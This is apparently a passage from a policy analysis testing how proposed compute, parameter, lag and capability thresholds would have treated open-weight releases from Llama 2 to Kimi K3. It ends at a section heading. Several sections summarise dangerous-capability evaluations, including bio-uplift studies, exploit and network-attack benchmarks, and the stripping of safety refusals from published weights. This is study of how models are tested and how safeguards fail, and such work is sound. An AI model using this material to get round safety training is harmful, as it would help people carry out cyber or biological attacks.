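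The consultation closed on 15 November. Two law firms' notes posted on the Legal 500 website in the following days still describe a draft, but neither is good evidence of what the ministries did with the comments. Jincheng Tongda & Neal based its analysis on documents up to 17 October, and Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), dated 20 November, describes the deadline as still to come. The registration duty lasts until a revised catalogue takes effect.

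### Whether any of them would have stopped a release

None of these rules would automatically have stopped an open-weight release. The European and Californian laws and China's registration system add duties. The two American federal rules did not restrict publication while they existed. SB 1047, which was vetoed, could have forbidden a release, but its threshold of 10^26 FLOP was five times the compute of the largest known Chinese training runs, so it would not have covered the Chinese models that dominated open releases in 2026.

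Most of these rules use compute to decide who must report, test or apply for a licence, then let the developer decide whether to release the model. Heim and Koessler don't require a government veto over release either, but they expect test results to influence which precautions follow. In Europe, test results can do this through the duty to mitigate systemic risks. In California, they affect precautions only as far as the company's own framework provides.

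China's draft contains the clearest candidate for a capability-based ban still under consideration. It would prohibit exporting AI technology that generates malicious code and adapts it to avoid detection, if the technology meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Automatic licences wouldn't help, because companies can get licences only for restricted technologies, not prohibited ones. The entry might cover only specialised hacking tools, since Jincheng Tongda & Neal suggest that a system's intended use could affect how officials classify it. If the final version also covered general models with the same abilities, a Chinese developer could publish a top-ranked general model only if it wasn't too good at writing malware.

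## Which releases of 2023 to 2025 each definition would have allowed

No law kept developers from publishing weights between 2023 and 2025, so they published models that some of the proposed definitions would have forbidden. Four of these models are enough to show how the definitions differ: Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Five rules apply to each:

- PauseAI's definition, which forbids training a general model with more than 10^12 parameters, more than 10^25 FLOP or capabilities that people expect to exceed GPT-4's;
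- MIRI's cap, which forbids training above 10^24 FLOP;
- a release ban at 10^25 FLOP, like the Centre for Future Generations' proposal of 2024;
- a 12-month lag on Epoch AI's index;
- a capability limit, which forbids publishing a model that substantially helps novices make a known biological weapon, even if testers have to retrain the model to bring that ability out.

The verdicts are inferences from these rules, except where a group or person gave their own view of a release. They also apply the rules retroactively. PauseAI's definition dates from a 2024 text, and MIRI chose its cap in 2025 for models that developers would train later, with better methods.

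### Llama 2, July 2023

The largest of Meta's three Llama 2 models has 70 billion parameters, according to *Evolution of meta's llama models and parameter-efficient fine-tuning of large language models* (2025). Meta's report *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says it was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 7.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The same report says the largest Llama 3 model took almost 50 times as much compute, which gives nearly the same figure for Llama 2.

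Llama 2 therefore falls just under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. If Meta had trained it on 2.4 trillion tokens, the run would have reached the cap. MIRI's draft would also have required inspectors to approve the run, because it used more than 10^22 FLOP. The model is far below both of PauseAI's numerical limits, and it was weaker than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released four months earlier.

The 12-month lag is harder to apply. It would compare Llama 2 with the best model of July 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Llama 2 may well have been better than anything available then, but Epoch AI hadn't built its index yet, and a regulator in 2023 would have had no agreed score to consult.

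There is little direct evidence about Llama 2's dangerous capabilities. The hackathon with a virology-trained copy of the model had no comparison group, so it didn't measure uplift. Meta's later tests of Llama 3.1, a much stronger model, found no significant uplift, which makes it unlikely that Llama 2 gave novices substantial help.

Some campaigners nevertheless objected to Llama 2. In 2023 they called a protest outside Meta's office in San Francisco, arguing that Meta's models were unsafe because anyone could remove the safety measures from published weights. They wanted Meta to stop before it published a more capable model.

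An AI safety researcher replied that the existing models were far less dangerous than the ones that worry most people in the field, and expected the Llama releases so far to do more good than harm. The researcher thought the protest should target Meta's policy of publishing weights, because of what future models might do, and that campaigners would otherwise later have to defend warnings that had turned out to be false. The organiser answered that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that later ones would be worse.

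One commenter pointed out that Meta's public models trailed the leading ones, so publishing them wasn't clearly bad for safety. This is the argument for a limit based on distance from the leading model. Another noted that Meta had also published base versions of its models, which had no safety training to remove.

The organiser found the message about published weights harder to explain than a general pause and planned to make the next few events about pausing. This may partly explain why pause campaigners have written so little about open weights. None of the thresholds that PauseAI and MIRI have since published would have prevented the release of Llama 2.

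### Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on 23 July 2024. Meta reports its training compute as 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. This figure is much more certain than most, because Meta also disclosed that it trained the model on 15.6 trillion tokens, so anyone can check the calculation from the parameter and token counts. Epoch AI lists the same figure with high precision. Even if it were three times too high, the model would still be above 10^25 FLOP.

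Llama 3.1 405B exceeds MIRI's compute cap by a factor of 38 and PauseAI's by a factor of almost four. Whether it passes PauseAI's capability test is less clear, because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes it as comparable to GPT-4 rather than better. It scored 51 per cent on a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, compared with 41 for a January 2024 version of GPT-4 and 59 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest of the closed models Meta compared it with on that test.

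The lag rule would also have forbidden Llama 3.1 405B, though narrowly. The model scores three points higher on Epoch AI's index than GPT-4, the best model of July 2023, which is within the normal error for a single model's score. A regulator that ignored differences that could be due to chance, as Epoch AI does when it measures lags, might have allowed the release.

Meta ran two studies of whether the model helped people do harm. In one, 62 volunteers from inside the company, half experienced hackers and half novices, tried a simulated attack with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the model as well. Neither group did significantly better with the model. Practice from the first attack should have made the model look more helpful than it was, which slightly strengthens the result. Meta also had its models attack a vulnerable machine on their own, and all 43 attempts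 to break in failed.

In the other study, teams of two had six hours to write a plan for a fictional chemical or biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a Llama 3 model that could search the web and a library of scientific papers. Some participants had no formal training, and others had some practical experience. Experts scored the plans, and the scores showed no significant uplift from Llama 3, either overall or for the 405B model alone. Meta concluded that publishing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely.

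This is good evidence that the model didn't greatly help people plan an attack, but the volunteers never had to do any laboratory work. OpenAI later criticised developers, including Meta, for assessing their open-weight models as released and not as an attacker could modify them. The criticism is fair, although Meta did more than count how often its model refused dangerous requests. On the evidence available in July 2024, a capability limit would have allowed the release.

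### DeepSeek-R1, January 2025

DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025, and it performed comparably to OpenAI's o1, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). R1 is a further-trained version of DeepSeek-V3, published in December 2024. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Only the active parameters count toward training compute, so V3's main training run took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

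The hardware figures give a similar estimate. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) reports that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. At a third of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the chips would have performed about 3.3 × 10^24 operations.

Turning V3 into R1 took little additional compute. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that 512 H800s ran for about 198 hours to produce a precursor, R1-Zero, and about 80 hours to train R1. Preparing example answers took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was about 147,000 chip-hours, or 5 per cent of what V3 took, so MIRI's estimate of about 4 × 10^24 for R1 is reasonable.

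R1 is therefore above MIRI's cap and below a 10^25 release ban. The estimate would have to be four times too high for R1 to comply with the cap, or two and a half times too low for the ban to cover it.

Neither of PauseAI's two numerical tests would have covered R1. Its test of expected capabilities would have, because DeepSeek had strong reason to expect R1 to be stronger than the original GPT-4. V3, the model R1 was trained from, already matched or beat GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both stronger than the original GPT-4, and the further training was meant to improve it.

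The lag rule gives the same answer. It compares R1 with the best model of January 2024, when updated versions of GPT-4 still led. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released five months later, scores only 130 on Epoch AI's index. R1 nearly matched o1, so it was well above that level.

MIRI's draft treaty would have treated R1 strictly even if V3 had existed before the treaty. At 30 to 50 per cent of the chips' top speed, the 147,000 chip-hours amount to 1.6 to 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which exceeds the draft's separate limit of 10^23 on further training. The last stage, training R1 itself, would have been within that limit, so a developer would have had an incentive to argue that R1-Zero was a separate project.

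The most useful evidence on R1's dangerous capabilities comes from OpenAI, which compared gpt-oss-120b with R1-0528, DeepSeek's update of May 2025. R1-0528 generally did a little worse on biology than a retrained gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI judged to be below its danger threshold. But OpenAI didn't retrain R1-0528, and says it therefore underestimated the worst that the other open models could do. A capability limit would probably have allowed R1, though this is less certain than for Llama 3.1 405B.

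### gpt-oss-120b, August 2025

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, with a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters, of which 5.1 billion are active per token, and its main training run took 2.1 million H100-hours. If the chips ran at 30 to 50 per cent of their top speed, the run used between 2.2 and 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or twice as much in 8-bit. MIRI's estimate of about 5 × 10^24 is in the middle of the combined range. To reach 10^25, the chips would have had to sustain two-thirds of their top 8-bit speed, which is unlikely. The 2.1 million hours probably exclude later training, but that training would have had to use as much compute as the main run to bring the total to 10^25.

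The model is less certain to have reached 10^24 than the chip-hours suggest. With so few active parameters, it would have had to process about 32 trillion tokens by the rule of thumb, and OpenAI says only that the data ran to trillions of tokens. With the 15.6 trillion that Meta used for Llama 3.1, the count would be below 5 × 10^23. The chips would then have been very inefficient, which is possible because they lose time moving data around in such models, but MIRI's higher estimate is more likely to be right.

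On OpenAI's own benchmarks, the model came close to o4-mini, a small closed model, and mostly trailed the larger o3. Without web access, it answered 17 per cent of a set of simple factual questions correctly, which was less than o3 and less than o4-mini's 23 per cent. Some users found it worse on unfamiliar tests than its published scores implied. Epoch AI scores it at 139.6, with a range of 134.5 to 142.7, and GPT-5, released two days later, at 150.

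Even the bottom of that range is above the 130 scored by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about the best a year earlier, so the lag rule would have forbidden the release. PauseAI's definition would have forbidden training the model, again only because of its expected capabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, recalls in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* that OpenAI had promised a state-of-the-art open model, so OpenAI must have expected its model to beat one from early 2023. Mowshowitz had hoped for something smaller, because small open models carry less risk of misuse, and was glad that OpenAI had stopped at 120 billion parameters.

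### What OpenAI's tests found

OpenAI did not release the copies of gpt-oss-120b that it had retrained to be as dangerous as possible. It tested them against its "High" capability threshold, which is nearly the same as a limit on novice uplift. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that lets them create known biological threats.

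The retrained model did well on questions about biological knowledge and badly at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures:

- On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how, every model OpenAI tested beat 63 per cent, the score of a strong PhD-level expert. None reached the 80 per cent that experts got by pooling their answers.
- On correcting errors in published procedures, every model fell short of the median expert's 42 per cent.
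- On correcting errors in unpublished procedures, every model fell short of 36.4 per cent, the score of a strong expert.

OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below High, beat the retrained model on most of these tests. In hacking, the two models were roughly equal, and OpenAI thought both were well below the threshold. Its safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in either field.

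SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR (2025), a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method as outsiders before release. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR considered six points most urgent and thought OpenAI had at least partly addressed all of them. But OpenAI hadn't published what score would count as High. It told METR that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but didn't share them or the reasons for them.

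METR reviewed only the method, not whether OpenAI should publish the weights. The tests also assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on further training but couldn't build such a model from scratch. They didn't cover cases such as a biology start-up retraining the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then publishing its version, which anyone could misuse.

OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss-120b would make openly available models much more dangerous in biology, and its answer changed during testing. At first it compared the model mainly with DeepSeek's R1-0528, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss-120b generally did better. Then Alibaba released Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot released Kimi K2, which OpenAI found competitive with the retrained gpt-oss-120b. It concluded that publishing its own model might add slightly to open models' capabilities in biology but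 wouldn't substantially advance them.

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, call this a moving target. They object that OpenAI relied on its own framework without external oversight, and that DeepSeek and Alibaba soon published models of similar capability without comparable evaluations. The objection about oversight holds because the outsiders who reviewed OpenAI's method could not have stopped the release.

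Ryan Greenblatt had estimated that open releases past the danger threshold would cause about 100,000 deaths a year. He accepted the comparison with other open models but not the conclusion about the threshold. He thought there was about a 25 per cent chance that people would eventually judge gpt-oss-120b to have met OpenAI's definition of High in this area. He also doubted that OpenAI's filtering of biology data had achieved much, since the model didn't seem noticeably weaker on any biology test.

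He guessed that the release would cause roughly 2,000 additional deaths in expectation from bioterrorism. His estimate is far below 100,000, partly because he thought the model probably fell short of the threshold and partly because similar models were already available. He said the number would be higher if OpenAI were the only company publishing such models.

Even so, he thought the release would reduce deaths over the longer term, and that safety researchers, including his own group at Redwood Research, could do better work with the model. He supported the release only tentatively because of the deaths he expected it to cause. He also thought the absolute level of danger mattered more than the comparison with other open models, because otherwise companies would race to the bottom.

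### Where the verdicts split

| Rule | Llama 2 70B | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | About 7.6 × 10^23 | 3.8 × 10^25 | About 4 × 10^24 | About 5 × 10^24 |
| PauseAI's definition (training) | Allows | Forbids, on compute | Forbids, on expected capabilities | Forbids, on expected capabilities |
| MIRI's 10^24 cap (training) | Allows, after inspection | Forbids | Forbids | Probably forbids |
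| 10^25 release ban | Allows | Forbids | Allows | Allows |
| 12-month lag | Unclear | Forbids, narrowly | Forbids | Forbids |
| Substantial novice uplift | Allows | Allows | Probably allows | Allows, unless testers must rule the ability out |

The release ban at 10^25 FLOP gives the strangest results. It would have forbidden Llama 3.1 405B, for which Meta found no significant uplift, and allowed R1 and gpt-oss-120b, which are better models and probably closer to being dangerous. Among other 2024 releases, it would have forbidden NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 340B, which took about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, and allowed Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which took about 6.3 × 10^24. Yet in Meta's comparison, Llama 3.1 70B solved 68 per cent of a set of competition maths problems and Nemotron solved 41 per cent.

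Defenders of the ban could reply that in mid-2024 nobody knew what a model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP could do, so caution was reasonable until someone had tested one. That uncertainty was a good reason to require Meta's tests, but a much weaker reason to forbid publication once Meta had run them.

PauseAI's definition uses the same 10^25 figure but gives the opposite answer for R1 and gpt-oss-120b because it also tests expected capabilities, so quoting the number alone misstates what the rule covers.

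MIRI's cap and the 12-month lag would both have blocked the last three models when they were released, but the lag rule would only have delayed them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, scores higher than Llama 3.1 405B, so Meta could have published its model by June 2025 at the latest. Google released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash on 17 April 2025, and Epoch AI scores it a fraction of a point above gpt-oss-120b, so OpenAI could have published its model by April 2026 at the latest. Under MIRI's cap, the companies could never have trained these models unless the treaty's technical body had granted an exception.

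A rule that allowed V3 but forbade R1 would have achieved little, because other companies could have trained V3 further themselves. At the price per chip-hour that *Reasoning Beyond Limits* implies for V3, the further training would have cost about $290,000. Many companies could have afforded that, though they would also have needed DeepSeek's skill or its published method. A regulator who thought R1 too dangerous to publish would have had to block V3's release in December, before DeepSeek had shown what further training could do.

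Whether a definition would have allowed a release also depends on which models were already public. OpenAI could say that gpt-oss-120b barely advanced what open models could do because R1, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 were already available. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which Alibaba published in April 2025, scores 139.3 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as gpt-oss-120b. If governments had adopted PauseAI's definition or a 12-month lag worldwide in 2023, R1 and Qwen3 would not have been public by August 2025. gpt-oss-120b would then have been a large step beyond anything people could download, and Greenblatt's estimate of the deaths would have been higher.

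## Which releases of 2026 each definition would have allowed

Meta disclosed enough about Llama 3.1 405B to check its training compute, and OpenAI published the results of trying to make gpt-oss-120b dangerous. Moonshot disclosed much less about Kimi K3, which had the highest score of any open-weight model on Epoch AI's index at the start of September 2026. NVIDIA's model catalogue lists the amount of K3's training text and the details of its testing data as undisclosed. Some of the definitions depend on those facts, so several verdicts for 2026 are rough inferences or unknown.

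Five releases show the problem:

- DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, in late April;
- MiMo V2.5 Pro, from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, in the same week;
- GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, with about 750 billion parameters, on 16 June;
- Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 27 July;
- Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, with about one trillion parameters, on 29 October.

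Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), published on 30 April, says V4 Pro and MiMo both came out the week before. Moonshot and Mistral each sold access to their model before publishing its weights. K3 reached Moonshot's users in mid-July, and SemiAnalysis dates the weights to 27 July. Mistral offered a preview on 6 October, promising the weights by the end of the month, and released them on time, as news.at's *Mistral Large 4* reports.

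### Counting parameters

Anyone who has a model's weights can count its parameters, so outsiders can check this part of a definition exactly. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is above both PauseAI's limit of 1 trillion and the 2 trillion in China's draft catalogue. The Straits Times names K3 as an example of what the draft would cover. V4 Pro is between the two limits, so its size would rule it out under PauseAI's definition but wouldn't require a licence in China. GLM-5.2 is below both limits.

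Mistral Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, and that rounded figure is too close to PauseAI's trillion-parameter limit to show whether the model exceeds it. The model is well under China's limit of 2 trillion, although a Chinese export rule wouldn't bind a French company anyway. Moonshot's earlier models, K2 to K2.6, also have about a trillion parameters, according to Artificial Analysis (2026).

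However, a model's size is a poor guide to its strength. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines nine sets of tests, and V4 Pro scored 44, though GLM-5.2 has less than half as many parameters. A limit on parameters alone, set between the two models' sizes, would have forbidden V4 Pro while allowing the stronger GLM-5.2.

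China's limit will probably cover many more models soon. Besides K3, the Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters are Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.8, according to ChinaTalk. As of 20 October, no model from DeepSeek, Xiaomi or Z.ai had crossed the limit, including Xiaomi's newer MiMo-V2.6-Pro, but ChinaTalk expects their next releases to cross it. Alibaba said in September that it planned models of between 5 and 10 trillion parameters.

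### Compute that outsiders can't check

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the document that accompanies the weights, gives one useful clue about compute. Only 104 billion of K3's parameters are active for each token. At six operations per active parameter, each token of training text costs about 6.2 × 10^11 FLOP, so K3 would reach:

- 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's cap, after 1.6 trillion tokens;
- 10^25 FLOP, the Centre for Future Generations' limit for open release, after 16 trillion;
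- 10^26 FLOP, the compute threshold in China's draft, after 160 trillion.

About 1.6 trillion tokens of training text would have brought K3 to MIRI's cap. Meta had already used more than that for Llama 2 in 2023, so K3 almost certainly exceeded the cap. Whether K3 exceeded the 10^25 limit is much less certain. Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and the same amount of text would have put K3 at 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, about 3 per cent short of the limit. Epoch AI estimates that the largest Chinese runs have used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so K3, V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and MiMo could each be above or below it.

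MIRI's cap would probably have stopped those three models too. V4 Pro has more than twice as many parameters as DeepSeek-V3. To stay under 10^24 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to train it with less than a third of V3's compute. GLM-5.2 is slightly larger than V3, and Xiaomi's biggest models have about a trillion parameters. A developer could get under the cap by making very few parameters active or by training on little text, but none of these companies had a reason to try.

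Mistral Large 4 has about 52 billion active parameters, half as many as K3, so its training would have reached 10^24 FLOP after 3.2 trillion tokens and 10^25 only after 32 trillion. Meta used half that many tokens for Llama 3.1, but 32 trillion is possible for a model that Mistral says can handle more than 160 languages.

If Large 4 was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, Mistral would normally lose the AI Act's relief for openly licensed models. According to news.at, Mistral's documents don't show how the company classifies Large 4. The relief may not apply anyway, because it is for models with a "free and open" licence, and Mistral's licence requires anyone who wants to offer the model as a service to buy a separate commercial licence.

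Outsiders can't apply a compute threshold to these models with any confidence because developers don't disclose enough about training. A law could fix this by giving a regulator the power to demand training logs, which could settle most of these questions quickly.

PauseAI's definition also covers any model that people expect to beat GPT-4, whatever its size or compute. All five developers must have expected that in 2026, so PauseAI's rule would have forbidden training all five models.

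### Months behind the leader

K3 is the easiest of the five to judge against the leading model, because Epoch AI has scored it. Its score of 157.3 was four or five points below that of the best closed model when Moonshot published the weights. Under a 12-month lag, Moonshot could not have published them until March 2027, a year after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro, the first model on Epoch AI's index to score higher. Under a six-month lag, it could have published them on 5 September, about six weeks later than it did.

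For V4 Pro the best evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. CAISI (2026) estimated the abilities of 35 models using a method from school testing, which treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions:

P(model solves task) = σ(ability of the model − difficulty of the task)

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The method estimates every ability and every difficulty at once, which lets CAISI compare models that attempted different sets of tasks. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which 400 points means ten times the odds of solving a given task. V4 Pro got 800 points and GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high.

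CAISI concluded that V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results suggested it was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months old. V4 Pro would therefore pass a six-month rule on CAISI's figure but not on DeepSeek's. CAISI's figure is more believable, because CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and included tests that developers couldn't have trained on. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, V4 Pro scored 74 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

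A 12-month rule would have blocked V4 Pro's release even on CAISI's figures, because GPT-5 didn't exist in April 2025. Under that rule, DeepSeek could have published it in August 2026.

GLM-5.2 is a closer case. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier. Z.ai had placed its coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but it scored 42 per cent on PortBench, where Opus 4.8 scored 61. A six-month rule would allow its release by only one of two other measures, Epoch AI's index and another composite. A 12-month rule would forbid it by both of those measures and by CAISI's.

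MiMo V2.5 Pro scored 54 on Artificial Analysis's index in April, two points above V4 Pro and six below GPT-5.5. V4 Pro would have failed a 12-month rule by about four months, so MiMo would probably have failed it too. The index is an awkward basis for a rule, though. GPT-5.5 led V4 Pro by 60 to 52 in April and by 55 to 44 in June, presumably because Artificial Analysis had changed the tests. A rule requiring a ten-point gap would have forbidden V4 Pro in April and allowed it in June, although neither model had changed.

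Mistral says Large 4 has the highest score on that index of any Western open-weight model, but that Chinese open models are ahead. On Epoch AI's index, K3's score was already below the six-month limit that applied on 29 October, so Large 4, which trails the leading Chinese models, would probably pass the six-month rule. Large 4 could be above or below the 12-month limit.

### What testers found about hacking

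UK AISI and CAISI first published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. A government with the power to block the release would therefore have had some evidence but hardly any time to use it. The testers could run only some of their evaluations because of the way Moonshot hosted the model.

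One test, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model has to turn each flaw into a working attack and earns credit for each stage it reaches. K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the victim's machine. The most capable American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

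In the 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. AISI's estimates of how far open models trail in hacking had implied that no open model would do this before August 2026, but K3's weights were public by the end of July.

One success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. If the rate is 10 per cent, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. The testers let each attempt use up to 100 million tokens, which would cost at most $1,500 even if Moonshot charged its output price of $15 a million for all of them. A real network might not have a route through it like the one the testers built, and failed attempts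 might alert its defenders.

UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended companies by itself when instructed to and given access to the network. Four closed models that anyone can pay to use had already finished the same simulation, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts. However, the testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to see their full abilities, and the public versions keep those safeguards. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The scores therefore overstate the gap between K3 and the American models for someone without special access.

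K3's size gives some protection against casual misuse. Moonshot publishes the weights in a compressed format that uses about four bits per parameter, but they still take up roughly 1.4 terabytes. That is more than the 1.28 terabytes of memory in sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored. But an attacker doesn't need to own the chips. Two weeks after the release, Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, reached the official weights through another company's servers with no filter.

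CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards as well as its ability. The model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which ask for a working attack without saying that the user means harm. Mistral's main safety figure is also a refusal rate. The company reports that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious hacking requests, which it says is the highest rate measured among open models. Mistral also admits that the model could make real attacks easier. Refusal rates are weak evidence of safety once users have the weights, and CAISI didn't test a version of GLM-5.2 with the refusals removed.

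### What testers haven't measured

Many people who want a capability limit care most about biology, where the evidence is much thinner. The joint assessment of K3 covers only hacking. CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covers five fields, including the natural sciences, but doesn't test for help with weapons. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, and the model answered more of them, and in more detail, than the American models did. But CAISI graded only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, so a detailed but wrong answer would have scored well.

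The open models do well on general science questions. GLM-5.2 correctly answered 91 per cent of a graduate-level set, the same as Claude Opus 4.8, and GPT-5.5 answered 96 per cent. But these questions test textbook knowledge, so the scores don't measure whether a novice would get further in a laboratory with a model's help. SecureBio has more relevant questions, on practical troubleshooting with biological agents that someone could turn into weapons, and has run them on closed models before release.

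When nobody has measured a model's danger, whether it can be released depends on who has to prove what. A regulator that had to show that a model substantially helps novices couldn't have stopped any of the five releases on this evidence. If developers had to rule out such help instead, the tests described here wouldn't have been enough to allow any of the five.

A limit on hacking ability would be easier to apply to K3, but it would still need a precise threshold. K3 would exceed a limit set at completing a simulated attack without help, but not one set at doing so in most attempts or at taking full control of a machine through a browser flaw.

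### The verdicts

The table uses the same rules as for 2023 to 2025, with a six-month lag and China's draft added. Releases are judged under China's draft as if it had been in force, although it exempts weights that are already public.

| Rule | DeepSeek V4 Pro | MiMo V2.5 Pro | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Mistral Large 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | Unknown, at most about 2 × 10^25 | Unknown, at most about 2 × 10^25 | Unknown, at most about 2 × 10^25 | Unknown, at most about 2 × 10^25 | Unknown |
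| PauseAI's definition (training) | Forbids, on size and expected capabilities | Forbids, on expected capabilities | Forbids, on expected capabilities | Forbids, on size and expected capabilities | Forbids, on expected capabilities |
| MIRI's 10^24 cap (training) | Probably forbids | Probably forbids | Probably forbids | Almost certainly forbids | Probably forbids |
| 10^25 release ban | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
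| 12-month lag | Forbids | Probably forbids | Forbids | Forbids | Unknown |
| 6-month lag | Allows, on CAISI's tests | Unknown | Depends on the index | Forbids until 5 September | Probably allows |
| China's draft (export licence) | Probably needs one, on rank | Probably needs one, on rank | Probably needs one, on rank | Needs one, on size | Doesn't apply; below the size limit |
| Substantial novice uplift | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

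The three verdicts on rank are guesses, because the draft doesn't specify a ranking. MiMo tied for first among open models on Artificial Analysis's index in April, with V4 Pro two points behind, and GLM-5.2 led the open models in June. If a top-ten place on any measure is enough, all three probably had one. The licence requirement wouldn't have stopped any of the Chinese releases if the commerce ministry had kept its promise to grant licences automatically for open-source technology.

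PauseAI's definition would clearly have forbidden all five models, so it no longer distinguishes between them. In January 2025 it forbade R1 because R1 was unusually strong for an open model. By 2026 it would have covered every notable release, including models far behind the leaders.

The 10^25 ban and the uplift limit, the two rules written to govern release itself, have "unknown" in every column. A law could remove the unknowns for the ban by requiring developers to report their compute. Removing them for the uplift limit would take skilled testers weeks of work on each model, and K3 was on sale for only eleven days before Moonshot published its weights.

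### How people reacted to Kimi K3

The loudest objections to K3 were about competition. Three days after K3's launch, Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing capacity to serve them, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism", which he called "a dystopian hellscape". His objection didn't depend on what K3 could do. OpenAI nevertheless signed the industry letter in favour of open weights that month.

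K3's price added to the alarm, though its price advantage over American models was smaller than some reports implied. Axios wrote that K3 approached the American frontier at a fraction of the cost, but Artificial Analysis found that it cost $0.94 per task on its index, about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 and only a tenth less than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.2 cost $0.32 and V4 Pro $0.04.

The Manhattan Institute reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build K3, and that the Trump administration considered sanctions against Chinese companies accused of doing this. The alleged theft would be a reason to punish Moonshot even if K3 were harmless, so it doesn't belong in any of the definitions.

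Dario Amodei published his statement on open weights on 27 July, the day Moonshot released K3, and he didn't call for K3 to stay closed. His position is consistent with the evidence. CAISI and AISI had found K3 well behind the American models at hacking, and their assessment didn't cover biological risks, which worry him most.

PauseAI's and MIRI's rules would have stopped Moonshot from training K3, regardless of any test results. Now that the weights are public, MIRI's treaty would restrict only further training of K3. It would limit that training to 10^23 FLOP, which is enough to train a model of K3's size on about 160 billion tokens of text.

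## How well training compute predicts dangerous capability

A limit on training compute works only if compute is a good guide to what a model can do. The releases of 2023 to 2025 give some reason to doubt this. A ban on releases above 10^25 FLOP would have stopped Llama 3.1 405B but allowed DeepSeek-R1, a better model that took about a tenth of the compute. Many supporters of compute limits accept that compute has become a less accurate guide, but they disagree with critics about how much this matters and whether regulators can correct for it.

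### Why compute used to be a good guide

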